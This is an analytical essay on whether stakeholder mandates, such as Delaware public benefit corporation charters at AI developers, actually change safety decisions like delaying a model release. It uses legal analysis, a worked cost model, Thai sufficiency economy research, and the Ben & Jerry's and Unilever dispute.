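# Stakeholder and shareholder objectives in AI developers' charters, and their effect on safety decisions

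## Shareholder value, stakeholder mandates and public benefit law

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company to maximise the wealth of its shareholders. The opposing stakeholder view is that directors should also serve the other people a company affects, such as workers, customers and the public. In 1931 the law professor Adolf Berle wrote that managers hold their powers only for the benefit of shareholders. The next year another professor, E. Merrick Dodd, answered that the public was coming to expect business corporations to provide a social service as well as make profits.

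The argument has reached artificial intelligence because OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models, are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter, the certificate of incorporation that legally creates the company. Most companies have no such stakeholder mandate, meaning a written duty or permission for directors to weigh the interests of people other than shareholders.

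Whether the mandate matters depends on what directors do when safety costs money. A developer that holds a model back for more testing loses sales and may fall behind a rival. Directors with a duty to consider the public might accept that loss where other directors would refuse it. But they might have accepted it without that duty, because they feared a scandal or a regulator, or thought the model dangerous to the company itself. Distinguishing these motives first requires some understanding of the law, mainly that of Delaware, the US state whose corporate law governs both companies.

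### What ordinary directors owe

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders, which means they must by law act loyally and carefully on their behalf. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, wrote that directors must seek to maximise the company's long-term value for its shareholders as "residual claimants", the people who own whatever is left once the company has paid everyone else.

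James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, tried to broaden that duty by suing its directors over reports that the company had put users' engagement ahead of their safety. He argued that most shareholders own shares across the whole stock market, so directors who serve shareholders should not make profits in ways that damage the rest of the economy. The directors replied that they ran Meta for its own value, and that Delaware law required this. Laster agreed and dismissed the claim.

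Laster acknowledged that businesses can impose costs on outsiders, which economists call externalities. His example is a factory that can choose between a cheap process that pollutes a lot and a more expensive one that pollutes less. The owners keep all the extra profit from the cheap process but bear only a small part of the harm from the pollution. Laster thought state corporate law was a poor tool for this problem, since companies that disliked Delaware's answer could incorporate elsewhere, and that regulation and taxes were better suited to it. Delaware law does forbid directors to break regulatory and tax laws for profit, even when the fine would be smaller than the gain.

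Under this doctrine, directors can still consider outsiders' interests, but only for the sake of shareholder value. Laster observed that a company whose conduct makes it a pariah will not create durable value for anyone, so directors should think about the harm they do. Another judge of the same court, Will, in *Back to Basics* (2026), described other interests as "a means, but not an end". She argued, with some force, that a board that can justify any decision by pointing to one stakeholder or another ends up accountable to nobody. AI is an awkward case because a developer can cite the benefit of humanity both for releasing a model late (it might be dangerous) and for releasing it early (it might cure diseases).

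### How much freedom they have anyway

Courts enforce the duty less strictly than it is written. Laster separates the standard of conduct, what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, the test a judge applies when somebody sues. For most decisions, that test is the business judgment rule. The judge presumes that the directors were loyal and informed, and a shareholder who cannot rebut that presumption loses, however badly the decision turned out. In *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware describes its approach as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. Will defends the rule by arguing that directors who faced a lawsuit over every failed risk would stop taking risks.

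Miller (2023) explains that courts also defer to directors on timing, so directors may spend money on employees, customers or research today if they hope to produce more for shareholders later. The goal must still be to benefit shareholders. A board that delays a product for safety reasons and mentions the company's reputation therefore faces little legal risk. But if the directors announced that the delay would leave shareholders poorer over any time horizon, and that they were doing it for the public anyway, they would be pursuing a goal the law does not allow. Will cites a 2010 Chancery ruling, *eBay v. Newmark*, in which the court held that such considerations "must lead at some point to value for stockholders".

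Lawyers disagree about how much room this leaves. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a reply to the Meta ruling, accepts that boards don't have to reduce harm to outsiders for the sake of diversified investors. But it objects that Laster's broad wording casts doubt on whether boards may choose to reduce such harm, as they were always supposed to be free to do.

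Directors have much less discretion when the company is for sale. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must try to get the best value reasonably available for shareholders. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) explains that judges also examine the sale process more closely, asking whether the directors acted reasonably in designing it. A safety-minded board is most vulnerable here, because a bidder who plans to scrap the safety testing can probably afford to pay more, and the directors of an ordinary company would struggle to turn that bidder down.

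### What a public benefit corporation changes

Founders who want a different aim can write one into the charter. Laster listed several ways to do this in an ordinary company, including stating its purpose narrowly and limiting directors' powers. Since 2013, Delaware has also offered a ready-made option, the public benefit corporation (PBC).

Section 365(a), the core of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires the board to manage the company in a manner that "balances" shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in the charter. The benefit can be almost any positive effect on people other than shareholders, including artistic, medical and scientific benefits and reductions in harm.

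The statute does not rank the three interests, set a minimum weight for any of them or provide a method for trading one against another. A board can give a dollar of public harm a tenth of the weight of a dollar of profit, or equal weight, and in either case it is balancing the interests. Critics of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring emphasized this point. Frazier (2025) reports in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier company, which capped investors' profits, put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, whereas a PBC need not put its mission first.

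Section 365(b) protects the directors who do the balancing. The law treats them as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest in the matter and made a decision that at least one sensible person could have approved. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, call this a statutory business judgment rule, which seems right, because PBC directors get much the same deference as ordinary directors, for a wider set of aims. Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest, so a founder with a large shareholding can still claim the protection when choosing between the stock price and the public. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance at all is not treated as having acted in bad faith or disloyally for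 the purposes of personal liability.

Enforcement is weaker still. Under the same section, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, or to the people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Plaintiffs suing a private PBC worth $500bn would therefore need a combined stake of roughly $10bn, and very few people who could afford that will sue to make the company earn less. Once the company lists on a national exchange, shareholders with $2 million worth of shares can sue.

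The company must also give shareholders a report at least every two years. The report must include the objectives the board has set for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards the board has chosen for measuring progress, and facts about the company's progress, with an assessment of it. The company need not publish the report or have its claims audited by an outside party unless its charter or bylaws require it.

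Giving up PBC status has also become easier. According to Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a company under the original law needed the votes of 90% of its shares to become a PBC and two-thirds to stop being one. The current statute requires no special vote, so a company can do either through the ordinary procedure for amending its charter.

Together, these provisions look more like a permission than a command, although section 365(a) uses the word "shall". Shareholders elect the directors, and only shareholders can sue them over the balance they strike, but shareholders' own money is at stake whenever the public benefit costs anything. Anthropic's lawyers evidently saw this problem. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe PBC status as the company's "first step", to which it added a trust with the power to elect directors.

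### The first ruling

For thirteen years, no Delaware court ruled on what duties PBC directors owe. This was becoming a practical problem by 2026, because the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to. The first decision came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*.

The company was MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, and early in 2025 it was running short of cash. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, gives the fullest account of what followed. Two lenders who already held about a quarter of the shares offered new money in return for the right to convert their debt into stock, raising their stake to about 85%. The conversion price was $2.25 a share, well below the price in the previous funding round. A committee of independent directors approved the deal. Other shareholders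 sued, complaining that the committee had not searched seriously for a better offer, which in an ordinary company is a *Revlon* claim.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. He reasoned that PBC directors have no duty to pursue only the best price, because that would be inconsistent with their duty to balance three interests. He left open whether judges should still examine the sale of a PBC more closely than an everyday decision. Cook decided the case under the safe harbour in section 365(b). The plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested and did not argue that the deal was "waste", meaning so one-sided that no reasonable person would enter into it. The remaining question was whether the committee was informed. Because PBC directors have to inform themselves about all three interests, he held that a complaint about only the shareholders' financial interest was insufficient.

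Morrison Foerster infers from this reasoning that a director might be able to defend a decision by showing that he or she considered any one of the three interests. The firm does not advise boards to rely on this defense, and Wachtell Lipton (2026) warns that PBC status is "not a free pass". Both firms tell directors to record that they considered each interest.

The ruling strongly helps boards that want to turn down money for the sake of their mission. A board can now cite a Chancery opinion when it refuses a higher bid from a buyer who would drop the mission. The ruling does not help anyone who wants to force a reluctant board to do the same. This first judicial test of the balancing duty was a dispute among investors over price. Nobody in the case argued about the students, and the complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to identify what kind of company MPower was.

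### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates what a mandate could change. Suppose an AI developer has a model ready to release. Three more months of safety work would cost the developer $3bn and cut the chance that the model causes a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would wipe out the developer's profits of $10bn a year and do $1,000bn of harm to outsiders.

To shareholders alone, profits of $10bn a year, continuing indefinitely, are worth $10bn divided by the discount rate, the annual rate at which the company marks down future money. At 10%, they are worth $100bn. Cutting the risk of losing that $100bn by one percentage point is therefore worth $1bn. The delay costs $3bn, so a company run for shareholder value releases the model now.

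Next, let *w* be the weight that directors give to a dollar of harm to outsiders. Zero means they ignore it, and one means they treat it like a dollar of the shareholders' own. One percentage point of $1,000bn is $10bn, so the delay is now worth $1bn plus *w* times $10bn. That exceeds $3bn when *w* is above 0.2. The general condition for delaying is

Δp × (π / r + w × H) > C

where Δp is the cut in the probability of disaster, π the annual profit at risk, r the discount rate, H the harm to outsiders and C the cost of delay.

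| Weight on outsiders' harm | Discount rate | Risk removed by delay | Value of delay to the company | Choice at a cost of $3bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 point | $1bn | Release |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1 point | $2bn | Release |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1 point | $6bn | Delay |
| 0 | 2.5% | 1 point | $4bn | Delay |
| 1 | 10% | 0.2 points | $2.2bn | Release |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.2 points | $2.8bn | Release |

Two companies with weights of 0.1 and 0.5 could have identical PBC charters, yet one releases and the other delays. Section 365(b) would protect both boards so long as they were informed and disinterested. A developer's PBC status alone is therefore not enough to determine which of the two it resembles.

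A low discount rate can lead a company to wait even without a stakeholder mandate. At 2.5%, the same profits are worth $400bn and the delay is worth $4bn to shareholders, so a company that gives no weight to outsiders waits. It does so at any rate below about 3.3%. A long horizon is therefore different from a stakeholder objective, though companies often talk about them together. Ordinary Delaware law already allows companies to take a long horizon.

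Directors' beliefs about risk can have the same effect. If they think three months of work would reduce the risk by four percentage points rather than one, the delay is again worth $4bn to shareholders, even at a 10% discount rate. No one can measure the probability of an AI disaster that precisely, so a frightened founder of an ordinary company may act just as a stakeholder mandate would suggest, while a relaxed board at a PBC may not.

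Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model whatever this company does. Most of the danger will then arrive anyway, and waiting reduces risk by only 0.2 percentage points. Even directors who give outsiders full weight find the delay worth $2.2bn, less than it costs, so nobody delays. The mandate would still affect the company's lobbying. A rule that made both companies wait would restore the full one-point reduction in risk, worth $11bn to the full-weight company but still only $1bn to the shareholder-value company at a 10% discount rate. The full-weight company should therefore lobby for the rule and the shareholder-value company against it.

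A ban on release before testing is complete would require every company to wait. The threat of damages afterwards would help less, because in this example the disaster has already destroyed the company and shareholders can lose no more than their shares.

In this example, PBC status makes a legal difference only in a narrow case. An ordinary board that wanted to delay could usually do so by citing reputation or the long term, and no judge would check its discount rate. A PBC board that wanted to release could also do so. The status matters when directors believe that the delay will cost shareholders $2bn on balance but want to delay anyway for the public's sake. In an ordinary company they must hide that reason or give up the delay, while in a PBC they can record it in the minutes. The difference grows when a buyer offers a high price for the company, because an ordinary board is then much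 less able to justify its decision by citing reputation or the long term.

### Five questions for each case

The value of *w* is not directly observable in real decisions, but five questions help separate the effect of a written objective from the effects of power, belief, competition, law and publicity.

1. What did the text require? A clause that ranks safety above profit sets a floor under the weight on outsiders. A duty to balance does not, and a statement of principles on a website may bind nobody.

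2. Who could enforce it? This means finding a person with the legal standing or the votes to act, and then asking whether that person would gain or lose money by acting. Under the PBC statute alone, the answer is shareholders above the threshold.

3. What did the safer or mission-serving option cost? Where the safe choice was also the profitable one, or cost next to nothing, a company's having made it is no evidence about its objective.

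4. Who decided what? A decision by the board under a charter duty is one thing, and a decision by a chief executive with a controlling stake is another, even if the press release cites the mission in both. The people who made the choice may also have held their views long before anyone drafted the charter.

5. Would a shareholder-value firm have done the same? This is the hardest to answer, because it concerns something that did not happen. The best evidence is a competitor without a mandate that faced a similar choice at about the same time. Failing that, there are sometimes internal documents or testimony in which the decision-makers gave their reasons before they knew how things would turn out. Where neither exists, patience and fear of bad publicity will often explain a cautious decision as well as the charter does.

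## The sufficiency economy as a way of running a company

The sufficiency economy is a Thai philosophy of moderation, reasonableness and resilience. King Bhumibol Adulyadej, who reigned from 1946 to 2016, developed it in speeches over several decades, and Thai governments adopted it as national policy. Business scholars then applied it to companies, arguing that managers should reject maximising short-term shareholder value, serve all stakeholders and aim at long-term profit. A Delaware public benefit corporation has a comparable aim in its charter, backed by a weak right for shareholders to sue. A Thai company can follow the sufficiency economy without such a clause, and nobody can sue it for falling short, so any effect on its decisions has to come from the people in charge.

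### A king's answer to the 1997 crisis

In December 1973 the king told an audience at Khon Kaen University that a country should develop in stages, first ensuring that most people had enough to live on, using cheap but technically sound methods, and only then pursuing prosperity. *Dharmic Sustainability at Work in Thai Companies* (Pisalyaput and Srivibha, 2018) begins its history of the philosophy with this speech. In his birthday address a year later, he wished everyone in Thailand "sufficient to live and to eat" (*The Philosophy of Sufficiency Economy*, Kyoto Review).

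Thailand pursued growth instead. According to Oxford Business Group, a business research publisher, the economy grew by an average of 7.6% a year from 1957 to 1997, while inequality rose and much of the country's forest disappeared. By the 1990s many Thai companies were borrowing in dollars. When the government let the baht float in July 1997, the currency collapsed. Companies that earned baht and owed dollars could see their debts double within months, and many went bankrupt.

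On 4 December 1997, the eve of his seventieth birthday, the king said that people had been "crazy about becoming a tiger", meaning one of Asia's fast-growing economies. The Bangkok Post's *Sufficiency economy a bedrock legacy* quotes his alternative: "The important thing is for us to have a sufficient economy." Many people took him to mean that every community should produce whatever it consumed. A year later he corrected them, calling that "a stone-age economy", and said he had no objection to luxuries for people who could afford them.

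The state planning board based its national development plans on the philosophy, and Thailand also wrote it into the constitution. In 2006 Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, gave the king a lifetime achievement award for human development and praised his thinking.

The philosophy has three components. For a company, moderation mostly means borrowing, producing and expanding neither too much nor too little. Reasonableness means working out the consequences of a decision, including those for the community and the environment, before making it. Prudence, which Thai writers often call self-immunity, means protecting the company against shocks, for instance by selling in several markets and keeping debts manageable. All three depend on two conditions, knowledge and virtue. Knowledge means gathering information and using it carefully, and virtue includes honesty, perseverance, generosity and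 harmlessness.

In *Development of the Sufficiency Economy Philosophy in the Thai Business Sector*, Sooksan Kantabutra illustrates the parts of the philosophy with a prototype company that makes ceramic tableware. The company turns down orders beyond its capacity (moderation), keeps to the product it knows (reasonableness) and sells in several markets (self-immunity). It also looks after its employees, suppliers and the public, even though this raises its costs and lowers its profit (virtue).

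### Honeybees, locusts and a theory of the firm

The planning board's 2007 guidance for business described followers of the philosophy as caring more about stable long-term profit than short-term results, and as sharing profit in a balanced way among customers, workers, business partners and shareholders. In 2003, Apichai Puntasen and colleagues had given researchers something more specific to look for, drawing seven practices from the king's speeches and business projects: inexpensive but sound technology, production within the managers' capacity, no greed for short-term profit, honesty, diversification, no unmanageable debts, and serving local markets before distant ones.

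Kantabutra, a management scholar at Mahidol University in Thailand, looked for Western support for these ideas and found it in the work of Gayle Avery. Avery had studied 28 long-lived enterprises and derived 19 leadership practices from them. She called the pattern "Rhineland" leadership, after the part of Germany associated with a form of capitalism in which companies answer to employees and other groups as well as shareholders.

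Avery later worked with Harald Bergsteiner on a more memorable version. *Sustainable leadership* (Avery and Bergsteiner, 2011) sets out 23 principles that separate "honeybee" from "locust" leadership. *Honeybee leadership* (Bergsteiner and Avery) defines locust leaders as those who seek the highest short-term returns for one group, such as the owners, often at the expense of everyone else. Honeybee leaders seek long-term benefits for many groups, including future generations. *Honeybees & locusts* (Avery and Bergsteiner) argues that honeybee behaviour makes companies more profitable in the long run.

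The contrast between honeybee and locust companies leaves out those that plan fifty years ahead solely for their owners. Such a company might still train its staff, keep its debts low and avoid scandals, because these practices are profitable in the long run. Honeybee habits in a successful company are therefore weak evidence that its leaders care about anyone besides the owners.

Kantabutra's own theory followed. In *Toward a theory of corporate sustainability* (2020) he and a colleague, Ketprapakorn, argue that a company should begin with a shared vision and shared values. Employees become emotionally committed to the vision, and the commitment leads them to take up five practices. Kantabutra explains each in a line in slides for scholars and managers, *จากปรัชญาของเศรษฐกิจพอเพียง สู่ทฤษฎีการจัดการธุรกิจยั่งยืนระดับโลก* ("From the sufficiency economy philosophy to a world-level theory of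 sustainable business management"):

- **Perseverance:** develop a workforce that keeps going when work is difficult.
- **Resilience development:** anticipate change and prepare for it.
- **Moderation:** maximise long-term profitability.
- **Geosocial development:** take account of culture, society, the environment and the economy as the company develops.
- **Knowledge sharing:** share knowledge inside the company and with outside stakeholders.

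The king used "moderation" to mean wanting less, and one early case study praised a jewellery company for not trying to maximise profit. Surprisingly, the slides treat moderation as a kind of profit maximisation over a longer period, which a patient shareholder would have no reason to oppose. The sample management plan gives the job "to optimize profits" to the sales and finance departments and measures their success by total sales and financial ratios.

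### What the studies of Thai firms found

In one of the first tests, Puntasen's team examined 296 small and medium-sized companies, from food producers to machinery makers, that had survived the 1997 crisis. Kantabutra reports that the team concluded all of the companies followed the seven practices.

A perfect score like that is weak evidence that a company's habits helped it survive, because the team looked only at survivors and could not tell whether the bankrupt companies had behaved differently. Suppose that 95% of small Thai companies in 1996 used inexpensive technology and dealt honestly with their suppliers, and that neither habit had any effect on survival. About 95% of both the survivors and the failures would then have had these habits.

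The next case studies had the same problem by design. Researchers working under a planning board subcommittee picked a paper products business, a jewellery company and a cement conglomerate partly because each had survived the crisis and led its market. Another case, a small Bangkok hospital, laid off nobody during the crisis, and its managers cut their own salaries. But it survived partly because its lender halved its foreign debt, which has little to do with the hospital's philosophy.

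Pisalyaput and Srivibha improved on this by comparing companies with high and low scores. They took the 50 companies in the SET50, an index of large companies on Thailand's stock exchange, and scored their boards on 63 items, using company websites and material from the exchange and the securities regulator. The scores ranged from 45% to 81%. Companies with higher scores had lower firm-specific risk, meaning their share prices moved less for reasons unrelated to the market as a whole. The correlation was −0.31, so the score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in this risk. The scores had no significant link with return on assets or return on equity.

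Even this modest result is open to doubt. The scores describe boards in 2012, but the share prices run from 2008 to 2012, so most of the price data predate the conduct meant to explain them. The score was also correlated with total assets, so company size may explain part of the difference. Pisalyaput and Srivibha call the study a pilot.

In *Scoring Sufficiency Economy Philosophy through GRI Standards and Firm Risk*, Korphaibool, Chatjuthamard and Treepongkaruna (2021) followed 34 listed companies from 2013 to 2018 and also found lower firm-specific risk where scores were higher. They scored each company from its own annual and sustainability reports, using 235 items from the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used standard for such reports. They counted all 235 items towards self-immunity, so a company could look more prudent simply by disclosing more.

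The 34 companies were those in a pool of 214 that had published sustainability reports throughout the period. A referee for the paper by Korphaibool and colleagues asked why they had narrowed the sample so far and whether this made the analysis less reliable. One of their estimates is also implausibly large. It comes from a method meant to isolate cause and effect, and it implies that an otherwise average company scoring one standard deviation above the mean would have a negative firm-specific risk, which is impossible on this measure.

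Even if companies that follow the philosophy do have steadier share prices, that doesn't show whether the stakeholder part of the philosophy matters. Steadier prices are good for shareholders, and Pisalyaput and Srivibha conclude that the practices are "aligned with investors' interests", so a company run purely for shareholder value would want to adopt them too. To test the stakeholder part, researchers would have to find decisions in which a company gave up profit for somebody else, and neither study looked for any.

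More recent work has not filled the gap. *The Interlink between Stakeholder Influence and Sustainable Practices* (2024) surveyed 62 employees at agricultural enterprises that already applied the philosophy. They said the groups that pushed their companies towards sustainable practices were employees, shareholders and competitors. Two of those three groups would put pressure on a company whatever its philosophy.

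### Siam Cement Group

The cement conglomerate in the early case studies was Siam Cement Group, founded in 1913, which remains the best-known corporate example of the philosophy. In 1996 it had more than 36,000 employees and ten business units, in industries from cement and paper to petrochemicals and cars. At the end of 1997, according to Pisalyaput and Srivibha, it owed about $6bn, 80% of it in foreign currency. It also had more than 30 projects under way, costing over $5.4bn in total, just as domestic demand for cement fell by 40%. Researchers present the group as a model of the sufficiency economy, but its expansion and borrowing were neither moderate nor prudent, and it went into the crisis with the same kind of foreign debt that ruined other Thai companies.

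Its managers postponed or cancelled projects, cut costs and exported more to make up for lost sales at home. They also gave lenders a plan to roll over the short-term debt. *Growth Tigers* (2010), an article preserved as a blog post, adds that the group issued $2.5bn of bonds in local currency to replace foreign borrowing. It later reorganised its ten business units into five. Pisalyaput and Srivibha link each step to part of the philosophy, treating open dealings with lenders, for example, as honesty and integrity. But most boards with $6bn of debt and collapsing sales would have done much the same, and their creditors would probably have insisted on it.

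Kantabutra cites a 2005 study by Kusumavalee which found that the group laid off no employees during the crisis, although layoffs were a common way to save money. Keeping them was presumably expensive at the time, so this is the closest the Thai evidence comes to a costly choice in a stakeholder's favour. However, the same study found that the group regarded spending on staff as a long-term investment, so an owner who cared only about long-term profit might have kept the workers too. A comparison with another indebted Thai cement maker would help settle the matter, but these case studies do not include one.

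Ownership makes the case even harder to interpret. *Growth Tigers* lists Siam Cement, which became the showcase for the king's philosophy, among the companies he controlled. The company's managers therefore had good reason to take his views seriously whether or not they shared them.

For *Sustainable leadership at Siam Cement Group*, Kantabutra and Avery interviewed stakeholders, observed the company at work and read its documents. They concluded that even a listed company can resist the pressure to do business as usual. But Siam Cement Group had a very unusual shareholder, so the conclusion may not hold for other listed companies.

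### Vagueness and royal politics

Critics complain that the philosophy can support almost any policy. Oxford Business Group reports that some took its emphasis on self-reliance as a reason for exchange controls and limits on foreign capital, while others took moderation as an argument against public spending. Supporters reply that these are misreadings, since the king accepted globalisation. They add that the financial crisis of 2007–08 showed the danger of ignoring moderation and prudence.

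The same problem arises inside companies. Kantabutra complains that Thai managers confuse the philosophy with corporate social responsibility and good corporate governance. He regards both as parts of it, and says a company could excel at both and still fail through imprudent management. The distinction is fair, but he uses the terms loosely himself. He explains all 19 of Avery's practices by the philosophy, and describes companies that spend money to improve quality as "moderate". If spending more and cancelling $5bn of projects are both moderate, the word is little help to a manager choosing between them.

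Other critics see the philosophy as royal politics. In 2006 the army overthrew Thaksin Shinawatra, an elected prime minister whose cheap credit and health care had made him popular with rural voters. The government the generals installed promoted the sufficiency economy as official policy. These critics saw a very rich monarch advising poor people to be content with what they had. Insulting the monarchy is punishable by up to 15 years in prison under Thai law, which discourages scholars in Thailand from criticising a king's ideas in print.

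Much of the research also comes from people close to the subject. Kantabutra presented his review at a seminar of the Crown Property Bureau, which managed the monarchy's investments, including its stake in Siam Cement. *Exploring sufficiency economy concept as a sustainability strategy*, a review of the wider field, ranks him as one of the field's two most influential authors and bases its model of sustainable business on his work.

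Supporters can cite the king's explanation, reproduced by Oxford Business Group, that people may have a lot as long as they do not take advantage of others. Kantabutra's comparison with Avery's companies is a better answer. Western enterprises with no connection to the Thai crown follow similar practices, so the practices must have some appeal apart from Thai politics. But this also weakens the theory, because it suggests that a company can arrive at the practices without the philosophy, and that Thai companies might have done so too.

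### When stakeholders and long-term profit conflict

The business version of the philosophy holds that all stakeholders count and that the aim is long-term profit. Its advocates tend to deny that these conflict. Bergsteiner and Avery write that sustainable leadership is "not a zero-sum game". Puntasen's team argue that the philosophy avoids internal conflict because it does not aim to maximise profit at any cost.

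But conflicts are easy to construct. Suppose a paper mill can lawfully save 100m baht a year by no longer treating its waste water, and that this would do 150m baht of harm a year to a village downstream. The villagers do not work at the mill, buy its paper or have any influence over the regulator, so the mill's owners would get nothing in return for treating the water.

Owners with a longer horizon lose more by treating the water, because the saving from stopping would recur every year. That saving is worth 1bn baht to owners who discount the future at 10% and 4bn baht to those who discount it at 2.5%. Patient owners have more reason to be cautious when a disaster would destroy the company's own future profits, but here all the harm falls on other people. At any discount rate, the mill will go on treating its water only if its managers give a baht of harm to the villagers more than two-thirds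 of the weight they give a baht of profit.

Kantabutra has answered this sort of problem in two ways. His early review said companies should be willing to sacrifice profit when stakeholders' interests require it, which would mean treating the water. His later slides said they should maximise long-term profitability, which would mean letting the waste flow unless geosocial development takes priority, and the five practices are not ranked. Kantabutra (2014), in *Measuring corporate sustainability*, also found some sign that the qualities that help a company survive crises may not be the same as those that help it deliver public benefits. According to Oxford Business Group's summary of the results, moderation was linked to surviving crises but not directly to delivering public benefits.

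By 2022, Kantabutra openly accepted in *System Theory of Corporate Sustainability* that companies face conflicting demands from their stakeholders, and he described his theory as an "interim struggle". He proposes "organizational ambidexterity", roughly the ability to pursue opposing aims at once. That skill may be useful, but the mill's manager still has to decide what to do about the water. The virtue condition looks more promising because it includes harmlessness, but the manager would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable, unless the condition were read so strictly that every cement works in Thailand had to close.

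In practice, whoever runs the company makes the decision. Kantabutra's theory relies on leaders to set the vision, act as role models and talk to employees about values. The vision he suggests for a drinks company, "To be the best socially responsible beverage provider in the world", leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and no enforcement body exists to correct a leader who interprets it selfishly.

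His policy proposals are mostly requests. He suggests that the stock exchange might reconsider quarterly reporting and create a sustainability index, and that companies might rethink short-term stock options. He also wants companies to put an employee representative on the board or involve local people in decisions about new factories. A worker with a board vote would have some power, but the proposal lets each company decide whether to appoint one.

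A company gives up very little by agreeing with the philosophy under these conditions. When the Thai Institute of Directors surveyed about 400 listed companies, more than 85% said they would apply it. Kantabutra, who reports this figure, judges in the same review that most Thai companies claiming to be socially responsible have no genuine concern for society, the environment or future generations, and treat the claim as marketing. He asks how many listed companies would forgo a quarter's profit to ease the public's pain when oil prices rise, and evidently expects that very few would.

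## Mission-bound companies outside AI

Unlike the Thai companies in the previous section, Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker from Vermont, had a board with a contractual right to defend the company's values against its owner. When the multinational Unilever bought the company in 2000, it left the social mission to this board, which it could not appoint or dismiss. In 2021 the board made a decision that Unilever opposed and that probably cost Unilever money, but Unilever found a way around the decision within a year.

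### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and took it public in 1984, keeping control through a special class of shares. They paid livable wages and campaigned against growth hormones for dairy cows. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and potential buyers were showing interest. In 2000 Unilever offered $43.60 a share, or $326m in total (Unilever, 2000), for a company with annual sales of $237m and operating income of $13.5m.

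The board of Ben & Jerry's sold the company even though Vermont law gave it a permissive stakeholder mandate. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that a 1998 amendment expressly let the directors of listed companies consider employees, suppliers and the community, and the possibility that staying independent would be best. *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (Page and Katz, 2012) calls the common belief that the law forced the directors to accept the sale a "popular legend".

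In return, Ben & Jerry's got a new board with eleven seats, of which Unilever filled two. Nine independent directors held the rest, chose their own successors, and could be removed only at the request of a majority of the nine. Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could also sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. This right is much stronger than any in Delaware's PBC statute, which lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance competing interests.

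The agreement gave Ben & Jerry's independent board "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, including a right to block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. It gave Unilever "primary responsibility" for finance and operations, and the power to appoint the chief executive. A decision about where to sell ice cream falls under both responsibilities, and the two sides have disputed the meaning of "primary" ever since. In the *Opposition to TMICC Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing posted by the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the former directors objected that Unilever's reading would subordinate their "primary" authority to its own.

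Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board argued in private for two decades. The best evidence that the mandate changed a costly decision comes from this period. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the company's plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the plant open. An owner interested only in profit would presumably have closed it, if the chief executive's calculations were right. However, this account comes from a lawsuit the board filed fourteen years later, and nobody has published what keeping the plant cost.

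### The decision on Israel

The businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to stop the settlement sales. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit and took a close interest in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, became chair in 2018. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in the settlements. A year later, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

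The announcement also said that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so leaving the settlements probably meant leaving Israel.

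More than 30 US states had laws against doing business with, or investing in, companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen responded by telling their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111m in shares. Zinger sued, as did some of Unilever's shareholders. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, who was buying shares, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott.

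In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by selling him Ben & Jerry's Israeli business. It announced that he would sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names throughout Israel and the West Bank. In the version of its statement published by yumda, Unilever said it had the legal right to do this because the 2000 agreement reserved financial and operational decisions to Unilever. Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue, according to Fortune (2022).

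The two sides settled that suit in December 2022. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5m for human rights and humanitarian groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. They then disagreed over which groups should receive the money, and in 2024 the board sued again, also accusing Unilever of blocking its statements on Gaza.

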